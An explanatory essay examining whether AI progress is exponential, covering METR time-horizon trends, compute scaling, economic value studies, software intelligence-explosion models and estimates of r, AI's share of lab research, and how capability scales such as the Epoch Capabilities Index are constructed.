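A METR employee, replying to critics online in a personal capacity, gave much the same account of the trend. The employee said that raw scores have risen roughly linearly on tasks spaced evenly by the logarithm of their length, and that models consistently do worse on the longer tasks. The employee disputed only the claim that the logistic curve caused the exponential growth, since a cruder curve also produced it.

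The spacing of task lengths can't create the trend by itself, because a model that completes half of all four-hour tasks does so no matter how many five-minute tasks are in the set. But in the same results, growth is linear in the number of tasks solved and exponential in the time the tasks take humans, so the trend's importance depends on whether human time is the right measure.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans can add much more difficulty for AI at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range it rises almost in proportion to the logarithm. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to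 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. On METR's revised figures, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour, so the models of 2023 and 2024 crossed the range where difficulty hardly changes, which may have made progress look faster than it was.

Growth has continued since that period. METR's revised horizon for o3, which it first measured in April 2025, is 121 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours ten months later, which implies a doubling every four months. Using the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, the doubling time would be about seven months.

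The slope is also more reliable than the level in other checks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. This is expected because multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would alter the slope. On a separate benchmark of machine-learning problems, described in *WeirdML time horizons*, the horizon doubled every 4.8 months, rising from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Opus 4.6. Language models guessed the human times for this benchmark, so it's weaker evidence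 about the level than about the slope.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only about 14 tasks in the range that determined the horizons of 2025 models, and that many of these were cybersecurity contests whose topics were public. A developer could have lengthened its model's horizon by training on such contests. It would be harder to distort a trend across several companies and many years this way, although all of these companies concentrate on code.

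The most serious criticism is that horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are far longer than those in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such extrapolations with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, for the same models. For the best models on 1 September, his extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies that the estimate is about 12 minutes. A large gap wouldn't surprise METR, which expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its own tasks are clean and easy to score, and it has found that agents do worse on messier ones.

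A constant gap would delay exponential growth but not end it. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizon did. If this slower growth continued for a few years, it would be strong evidence against the view that benchmark trends carry over into ordinary work. Four months is a short record, though, and staff may give their models harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

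### The time horizon against compute

All these trends run over calendar time. Whitfill and colleagues also looked for the return on training compute, by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Within a family the methods stay nearly the same, so most of the difference comes from compute. The researchers inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. On logarithmic axes the points lay close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with a slope of about 0.45:

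time horizon ∝ (training compute)^0.45

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the horizon by about 2.8, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute. This fits both sides of the dispute. Each equal step in the logarithm of compute multiplies the length of task, as the optimists say, but tasks ten times as long need roughly 160 times the compute. The line also shows signs of bending downwards at the top. Every Llama model trained on the same text regardless of its size, and correcting for this removes part of the bend. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

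They then estimated the effect of slower compute growth using OpenAI's spending forecasts, under which growth begins to fall around 2028. AI would reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the improvement has to happen after the slowdown. The delays would be longer if the downward bend is real, with week-long tasks, for example, coming seven years late instead of two. Including researchers' labour in the model changes little, since halving the growth of compute would then cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

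The horizon has since grown faster than even the forecast without a slowdown predicted. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's level in August 2025, it would have reached a 40-hour work week in 2027 or 2028, but GPT-6 Astra reached that level in 2026. Under Whitfill's model, a doubling time of 3.6 months instead of seven would require compute to double about twice as often as before, unless the relation between compute and the horizon has changed. Reinforcement learning is one possible reason for a change, because neither model family in the comparison consists of reasoning models.

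### What the gains are worth

Sinha and colleagues suggest that task length may be a guide to economic value, because employers often pay people for their time. If value rose in proportion to the time horizon, then by Whitfill's slope, ten times the training compute would multiply value by 2.8, well short of the tenfold increase needed to keep pace with spending. Better methods would help, since they lengthen the horizon without more compute. Value might also rise faster than task length if an agent that can finish a whole project is worth much more than one that does pieces of it. But a model that completes week-long tasks half the time is worth less than its horizon suggests if somebody has to spend a day checking whether each result is correct.

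In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, each with one of 13 language models or with none. For every tenfold increase in the model's training compute, translators worked 12.3% faster, their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations, and they earned 16.1% more per minute. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators.

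A constant 16.1% gain in a translator's earnings per minute for each tenfold increase in compute is exponential in the logarithm of compute, as optimists describe. The effect is still small, because doubling those earnings at that rate would take about 44,000 times the compute.

In a second paper titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) ran a similar experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in models reduced task time by 8%, with 56% of the gain due to compute and the rest to better methods. Ten years at this rate would cut task time to 43% of its original length, while METR's horizon multiplied several-fold in a single year. The gains were also much smaller in agentic work, where the model uses tools over a series of steps. If longer horizons were already producing exponential value, one would expect to see it first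 in agentic work.

Neither experiment closely resembles the case Altman has in mind. People used the models as assistants and still had to read the output and decide what to do with it, which limits how much time even a very good model could save them. Results from thirteen models also can't show whether the curve turns upwards for models better than those tested. A developer pays for training once, while every user benefits, so a 16% improvement could repay a tenfold larger training run if enough people used the model. The investment would then make sense even if value isn't super-exponential in intelligence.

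Value could still jump when a model becomes good enough to do a job without help. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, looked for that point in November by giving six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, so none could yet take over an employee's work there.

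## The view that AI doing AI research would make growth faster than exponential

AI researchers differ from other workers AI might replace because their work improves AI. If an AI system did their job, each improvement to it would help produce the next. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design its own superior successor. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

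In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky recast the idea as a question about investment, namely how much intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, and thought an explosion might last anywhere from seconds to years. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as the effort going into a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If AI supplies all the effort, growth is exponential when resistance stays constant and faster than exponential only when resistance falls.

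Neither had evidence from modern machine learning. Researchers at Forethought have since tried to supply it. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, separates the feedback loop in AI software from the loops in chip design and chip production. The software loop could start first because it needs no new factories. Davidson and Houlden (2025) model it in detail in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

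### The loop, one doubling at a time

In this model, software means every source of progress except added compute, including algorithms, training data and fine-tuning. Software doubles when the same compute can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when some other improvement is equally valuable. Compute stays fixed, and AI does all the research.

Let *r* be the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, meaning all the research done so far. Suppose software has just doubled. The AI researchers run on that software, so there are now in effect twice as many of them. But the easiest ideas are gone, and the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. Dividing the work by the workforce gives the time it takes, relative to the last doubling:

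2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 1.2, the work grows 1.78-fold while the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. With r = 0.8, the work grows 2.38-fold, so each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Tenth doubling takes | First ten take | First twenty take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.8 months | 25 months | nearly 14 years |
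| 1 | 1 month | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 11 days | 6.3 months | 8.3 months |

At r = 1.2 growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling time is 11% shorter than the last, rather than 50% shorter, but infinitely many doublings would still fit into 9.2 months. At r = 1 growth is exponential. At r = 0.8 software grows roughly as the fourth power of time, which is slower than exponential but never stops.

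The simple formula assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice they duplicate each other's work and compete for chips, so Davidson and Houlden multiply the exponent by a factor *p*. Their median assumptions give *p* = 0.3. With *r* = 1.2, each doubling then takes 97% as long as the last instead of 89%. Growth still accelerates when *r* is above 1, but the acceleration is much harder to notice at first.

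Software grows hyperbolically here, but capability need not follow the same curve. Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of effective compute adds as much capability as it has in recent years, so returns are logarithmic. Their forecast is therefore compatible with Ord's view that equal gains require exponentially more resources. Unlike Ord, they think AI might multiply effective compute very quickly without new chips.

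The model also has a ceiling, which Davidson and Houlden guess is 6 to 16 factors of ten above the software of the first AI able to automate the research. They assume that r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at their median of 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on.

Their simulation starts when AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times the labour, but they expect software progress to become only about 8 times faster at first, with a range from 2 to 32. They see about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would then fit more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that they would fit in more than ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact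 numbers.

The first of these forecasts depends less on r than one might expect. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so an eightfold software speed-up held constant for a year would give four years of overall progress. That would be a jump to a faster exponential, but growth is only faster than exponential if r stays above 1.

### What the data say about r

The best data come from chess. Each time the developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, adopt a change, they estimate how many Elo points it adds. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts those points into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measures research input by the number of tests run on proposed changes. It estimates r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the threshold of 1 is slightly more than one standard error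 above the estimate.

Epoch AI also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and programs that solve logic puzzles known as SAT problems. In these fields it had only an average growth rate for efficiency, which it compared with growth in the number of authors publishing relevant work. All four median estimates were above 1, but none significantly. Epoch AI puts more weight on its estimate for chess.

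The value of r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, a common objection to an intelligence explosion, so the question is how much harder they get. For the whole US economy, economists have estimated r at about 0.32, and Epoch AI's replication gave 0.25. If AI research were like the average industry, the loop would die out. For software, r appears to be much higher, though it could fall as the field matures.

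Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI estimated r for language models in two ways in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Using the number of published papers as the research input, they found an r above 1, with the whole 90% interval above 1. The other estimate uses OpenAI's resources from 2022 to 2025, when the company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled each year. With compute given two-thirds of the weight, these figures imply an r of about 0.96.

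Both measures of input are incomplete. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas borrowed from computer vision, such as the residual connections in the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. The measure based on OpenAI's staff and compute excludes academic research. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's figure for computer vision and adjust it for the conditions of an intelligence explosion.

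| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other gains after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software matures | 1.2 |

The final estimate is close to the initial one only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel, and several of those corrections are guesses. Davidson and Houlden account for this uncertainty with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, from which they get a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate.

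Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the underlying model applies to an intelligence explosion. Economists designed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. The basic version puts no hard limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. It also measures research effort by the number of researchers, although one smarter researcher may be worth far more than two ordinary ones. Some of these problems would raise the estimate and others would lower it, so Ho and Whitfill want experiments instead of more modelling.

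### Whether research can speed up without more chips

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas, which takes compute. If AI researchers multiply while the number of chips stays fixed, each one gets less compute.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort, and the explosion fails whatever r is. Estimates from AI companies' data put the elasticity above 1 if compute means the total a company has, but below 1 if it means the number of experiments the company can run at the scale of its largest models.

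Most forecasts assume an elasticity of exactly 1, the case in between. More labour then always helps, but its effect is multiplied by labour's share of the research input. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two-thirds, based on how AI companies divide their spending. Labour's share is then about a third, which cuts r to about a third of its original value and brings all their estimates of r below 1.

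Davidson and Houlden cut r only from 4 to 3 because, they argue, the most important experiments are about as large as a full training run. Companies have had more compute each year, but the largest models have grown too, so the number of such experiments has hardly risen. If more compute did not allow more of these experiments, it contributed less to past progress. The size of this correction could decide the outcome. Their median assumptions elsewhere give labour and compute equal weight, and if they had halved r here, their other adjustments would have brought it to about 0.8.

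Researchers' guesses are more favourable to an explosion. Davidson and Houlden report that researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, expected to make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds, the same cut would slow research by nearly 80%, if progress were proportional to research effort. But people who have never worked under such a cut may misjudge its effect. Losing nine-tenths of the chips is also a different change from going from one researcher per cluster to a thousand.

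Better software might ease the shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs. But the saving would be small if researchers can only tell whether a method works by testing it on the largest models, and those models still need as much compute as before. Outside the simulation, companies would also keep buying chips, which helps the case for accelerating growth but weakens the case that software alone could cause it.

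### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Some methods help little in a small model but a lot in a large one. Ablation experiments, which remove methods one at a time, have also shown this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, concedes that this makes published values of r too high. His example, with invented numbers, is the mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each token. It might save 10% of the compute in a small training run, but make a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If researchers discover the method just before training runs grow, they later attribute the whole fourfold gain to better software. During an explosion with fixed compute, they would get only the 10% saving.

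The size of the error depends on how much compute grows between the discovery and the measurement. Davidson expects only a small correction because he thinks companies measure progress every few months, which leaves little time for compute to grow. He illustrates the error with a company that trains one model on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another, using new methods, on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, the new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. A fair comparison would use the new methods to train a model on only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the new methods are actually 2.5 times as efficient.

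Because r depends on the logarithm of the gain, lowering the gain from 3.3 to 2.5 cuts r by about a quarter, enough to take it from 1.2 to 0.9. Davidson's numbers are only illustrations, and the estimate of 1.2 already includes a cut for fixed hardware, so subtracting the full quarter would partly count the same problem twice. Still, the central estimate is so near the threshold that even a small correction can move it to the other side. Davidson asks companies to publish the comparison, which they could make with their own models.

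### How much AI research AI now does

The full feedback loop needs AI to do all of the research. Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models on a scale proposed in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The scale runs from 0, where AI adds nothing to a task, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. To count as leading, AI must reach level 4, where it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.

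The rise within six months is remarkable, but the figure relies on Claude models judging Claude's own work. The threshold can also exaggerate the change, because the share would jump if many tasks moved from just below level 4 to just above it, even if researchers worked much as before.

OpenAI described similar changes in September in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers write code faster and run more experiments. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity.

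If AI does 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% takes as long as before, the whole job gets done only 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. If AI does 90%, the job gets done at most ten times as fast. These figures assume that the percentages measure working time and that people cannot move to the remaining tasks. If they can, research may speed up more. AI help below level 4 also saves time but isn't counted in the 26%.

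Code output has the same weakness. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, considers the case in which everything other than coding is a strict bottleneck. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise output only to a fixed limit, which is double the original output if coding used to take half the time. A reader of his analysis reported that their company now tests many more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. A research group could likewise run ten times as many experiments and learn much less than ten times as much, especially if the extra experiments were ones it used to skip as unpromising.

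Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are also inconclusive. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report (2026) found the company's staff survey to be weak evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are poorly calibrated when they estimate such effects. By August, Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found AI capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

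Even a reliable figure for researchers' productivity would not show how much that productivity speeds up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean speeding up researchers' work about 40-fold, and disagrees with the estimate. It guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough, and says another group's forecasting model implies around eightfold. If the relation is a power law, a fourfold speed-up of researchers' work would make AI progress about 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's guess.

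## Whether capability has a unit in which the question can be answered

Saying that AI progress has become twice as fast requires a scale on which one gain in capability can be twice the size of another. A scale with equal steps, called an interval scale, makes this possible. Temperature in Celsius is one example. The step from 10 to 20 °C equals the step from 20 to 30 °C, so it makes sense to ask whether a room is warming at a steady rate. A ranking isn't an interval scale, because the first and second runners in a race may finish a second apart, and the second and third an hour apart.

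Calling growth linear or exponential compares the size of one gain with the size of the next, so it requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. Calling one model "twice as capable" as another also requires a true zero, which the Celsius scale, for example, lacks. If AI tests show only which model is better, any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order is equally valid, and some rescalings turn a straight line into an exponential curve.

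### Five models on four scales

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions on which experts with PhDs score 65%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. The table gives five models' scores as percentages and as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Epoch AI ran the tests and also produced the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) values. The table uses each model's best GPQA Diamond result. The time horizons are METR's revised figures, published in January 2026, so GPT-5's is longer than the 2 hours 17 minutes first reported. METR corrected a fitting mistake in March, and its current figures differ somewhat.

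| Model | Release | GPQA Diamond | Log-odds | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 42% | −0.32 | 126.0 | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 49% | −0.04 | 128.8 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 80% | 1.39 | 141.8 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 82% | 1.52 | 147.1 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85% | 1.73 | 150.0 | 214 minutes |

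Dividing the gains by the time they took gives the pace of progress.

| Average gain per month | GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 | Apparent shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, percentage points | 3.3 | 0.9 | flattening |
| GPQA, log-odds | 0.15 | 0.06 | flattening less |
| ECI, points | 1.4 | 1.5 | nearly straight |
| Time horizon, minutes | 5.8 | 29 | accelerating |
| Time horizon, doublings | 0.38 | 0.34 | nearly straight |

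Depending on the scale, progress slowed to less than a third of its earlier pace, held steady or sped up almost fivefold. Two periods are too few to establish a trend, but more data wouldn't remove the disagreement. All the scales rank these models in the same order and differ only in how far apart they place them.

Scores have since come close to the top of the percentage scale. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and Vals AI has archived its *GPQA Diamond* page because it no longer runs the test on new models. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is smaller in percentage points than the gain from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (11 against 31) but larger in log-odds (1.52 against 1.43), though two different organisations ran the tests.

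Log-odds also have a problem near the top of the scale, where a single answer can change them a lot. At 96.3%, one more right answer out of 198 adds about 0.16, more than the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3. Guessing also affects the comparison, because GPQA questions have four options and a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. The step from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o is 1.3 times the step from o3 to GPT-5 before correcting for lucky guesses, and twice that step after.

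### How the ECI combines benchmarks

No single test covers the whole range from weak models to strong ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore joined many tests together with a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and

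expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
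| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A score of 72% on ARC-AGI and one of 59% on WeirdML both correspond to an ECI of about 150, so two models can be compared even if one took only ARC-AGI and the other only WeirdML. A computer adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index now draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

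### What comes from the data and what from the formula

The order of the models and the finding that one number summarises them fairly well both come mostly from the data. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains 81% of the variation on average. It does worse where developers specialise. For example, Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fall short on one that involves images.

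*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the ECI with an index made from a different set of benchmarks. Across 118 model versions, the correlation is 0.95 for scores and 0.97 for rankings. This is good evidence for the order of the models, but two indices could agree this closely even if a one-point gain represented different amounts of capability at different points on both scales.

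The zero of a capability scale and the size of its points are conventions. Ho and colleagues gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now assigns the same two models scores of 130 and 150. GPT-5's score is 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the old scale and 15% higher on the new one, so neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is.

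The spacing between models depends on the choice of a logistic curve. On any one benchmark, this curve makes the step from 80% to 95% slightly larger than the step from 50% to 80%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which makes the first step half as large as the second. The two versions fit the scores almost equally well, explaining 86% and 87% of the variation. The choice probably matters less once a model has taken many tests, because some of its scores will fall near the middle of the scale, where the two versions nearly coincide.

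A more drastic change of scale makes no difference to the fit at all. Replace *C* with x = e^C and *D* with d = e^D, and the formula becomes

expected score = x^α / (x^α + d^α)

Every prediction is the same as before, but *x* rises exponentially wherever *C* rises in a straight line. No benchmark result could therefore favour *C* or *x* over the other. METR uses the same formula for the time horizon, where *x* is the horizon and *d* is the time a human takes to do the task. As this would suggest, Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the time horizon, which accounted for 85% of the variation. When the ECI launched, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon.

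The index's formula contains neither dates nor compute, so nobody built a straight trend into it, but the trend is straight only in *C*. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, though other things people care about need not rise in proportion. Public reaction doesn't match this very well. In a fit that includes older models, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.6 times the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases in between made the later jump less striking, and that data on the early models are limited. In minutes of time horizon, the later jump is at least 60 times the earlier one, which can't have exceeded GPT-4's whole horizon of 3.5 minutes.

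The choice of curve matters even more in forecasts. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) refits METR's data with separate terms for base models and for reasoning. An S-shaped curve fits best of the three it compares, and implies a plateau soon. METR rejects S-shaped fits because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly move the predicted ceiling. Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra's week-long horizon shows no sign of the plateau.

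### The case for the logarithm of compute

Some people accept that the scale is a choice but argue that the logarithm of effective compute is clearly the best one, because it makes the curves of different benchmarks look alike and so gives the simplest description. A typical benchmark score plotted on this scale follows a symmetrical S-curve, rising from 10% to 90% over 0.5 to 2 orders of magnitude, and about 1 on average. The curves would be lopsided if plotted against effective compute itself, and those of harder benchmarks would be far wider.

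One advocate of this scale uses it to compare AI with people. Some modern IQ tests rely on logistic curves like those of the ECI. The share of people who answer a question correctly typically rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, though for some questions it takes 25 and for others more than 70. The advocate reasons that if a tenfold increase in effective compute takes an AI across such a curve, it is equivalent to about 50 IQ points, with a range of 25 to 100. At 50 points per tenfold increase, going from IQ 100 to IQ 1,000 would take 18 such increases.

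Critics replied that the curves look alike because of how people design benchmarks. Nobody publishes a test that current models already pass, authors choose a mix of questions that won't be solved too soon, and any fixed test must level off near 100%. The advocate answered that these habits don't explain why the logarithm makes the curves symmetrical and similar in width. But the widths aren't very similar. WeirdML's curve is 2.7 times as wide as ARC-AGI's, and an author can widen a benchmark's curve by adding easier and harder questions. Because a range of difficulty widens the curve, comparing whole benchmarks with single IQ questions is misleading. A single question would give a narrower curve than a benchmark, and so more than 50 IQ points per factor of ten.

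In direct tests using IQ questions kept off the internet, however, the best models' scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as the advocate assumes, this rate is below the bottom of the estimated range. The advocate treats it as a lower limit because AI finds some questions much easier than people do and others much harder, which spreads its improvement over a longer period. That may be right, but it also means that people and AI don't share a single order of difficulty, which the conversion between human and AI ability requires.

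Another critic pointed to small models that seem to trail their larger counterparts by much less than 30 to 100 IQ points. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna is 5 ECI points below GPT-5.6 Sol. The advocate attributes this to distillation, in which a small model learns by imitating a large one and so gets more from its own training compute.

The proposal also risks being true by definition. If the unit of intelligence is the logarithm of effective compute, intelligence must rise linearly with that logarithm, and the question becomes how much each unit is worth.

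The advantage of measuring capability in effective compute is that researchers only have to judge when two models are equally capable. The number of operations then determines the spacing between levels of capability. This would give a proper interval scale if better methods saved the same share of compute at every model size. But some methods save a much larger share in large models than in small ones, so a scale based on the methods of 2020 would have different spacing from one based on those of 2026.

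### How stable the curves are

Raw training compute is easier to count than effective compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether raw compute predicts benchmark scores, using about 5,000 existing model versions and more than 2,000 they evaluated themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. These scores include the effects of any further training by developers. The researchers fitted an S-curve in log compute to models from one period and checked it on models from the next.

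On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves predict that the best score a model can realistically reach is 83% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark.

For models with 13 billion parameters, the best realistic score on MATH rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in the data. On MMLU-Pro, a test that relies heavily on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of the improvement may come from training small models on more text, since the comparison holds model size fixed but not compute. Still, a given amount of raw compute clearly doesn't correspond to a fixed level of mathematical ability.

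The S-shape is weaker evidence than it looks, because every percentage has to level off by 100%. Zhang and colleagues' more flexible alternative also had a built-in ceiling, and its average error on newer models was 2.4 percentage points, against 2.2 for the S-curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. So compute helps to predict scores, but that doesn't show that equal steps in log compute are equal steps in ability. Better support for a single scale comes from their finding that three underlying factors explained about 95% of the variation across the six benchmarks, and that only one of them rose clearly with compute.

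### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

A dispute over "emergent" abilities arose in 2022 from how models were scored. Researchers had listed tasks, including arithmetic with several digits, on which small models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well. The following year, critics argued that all-or-nothing scoring had produced many of these jumps. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits, and the chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99% as models grow. If the digits are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises from about 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. Steady improvement on individual digits therefore looks like a sudden jump when only whole answers are counted.

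The critics were right that a jump in a score needn't mean a jump inside the model. Zhang and colleagues cite later work by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, who found that performance looks more predictable when models have trained on the kind of task in the test. Some of the apparent suddenness may have come from differences in that training. But the smoother measure isn't always the more useful one. An accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so the jump from nearly right to right is real for them. Scores on particular benchmarks also follow compute less reliably than loss does, which still makes them difficult to forecast.

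### Units from outside the tests

A quantity measured outside the benchmarks could define the distances between capability levels, but it would answer a narrower question than how general capability grows. One possible quantity is strength in head-to-head contests. If each model has a strength *s*, and A beats B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B), then doubling A's strength doubles its odds against every opponent. Strength also has a true zero, at which a model always loses. Exponential growth in strength appears as linear growth on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic.

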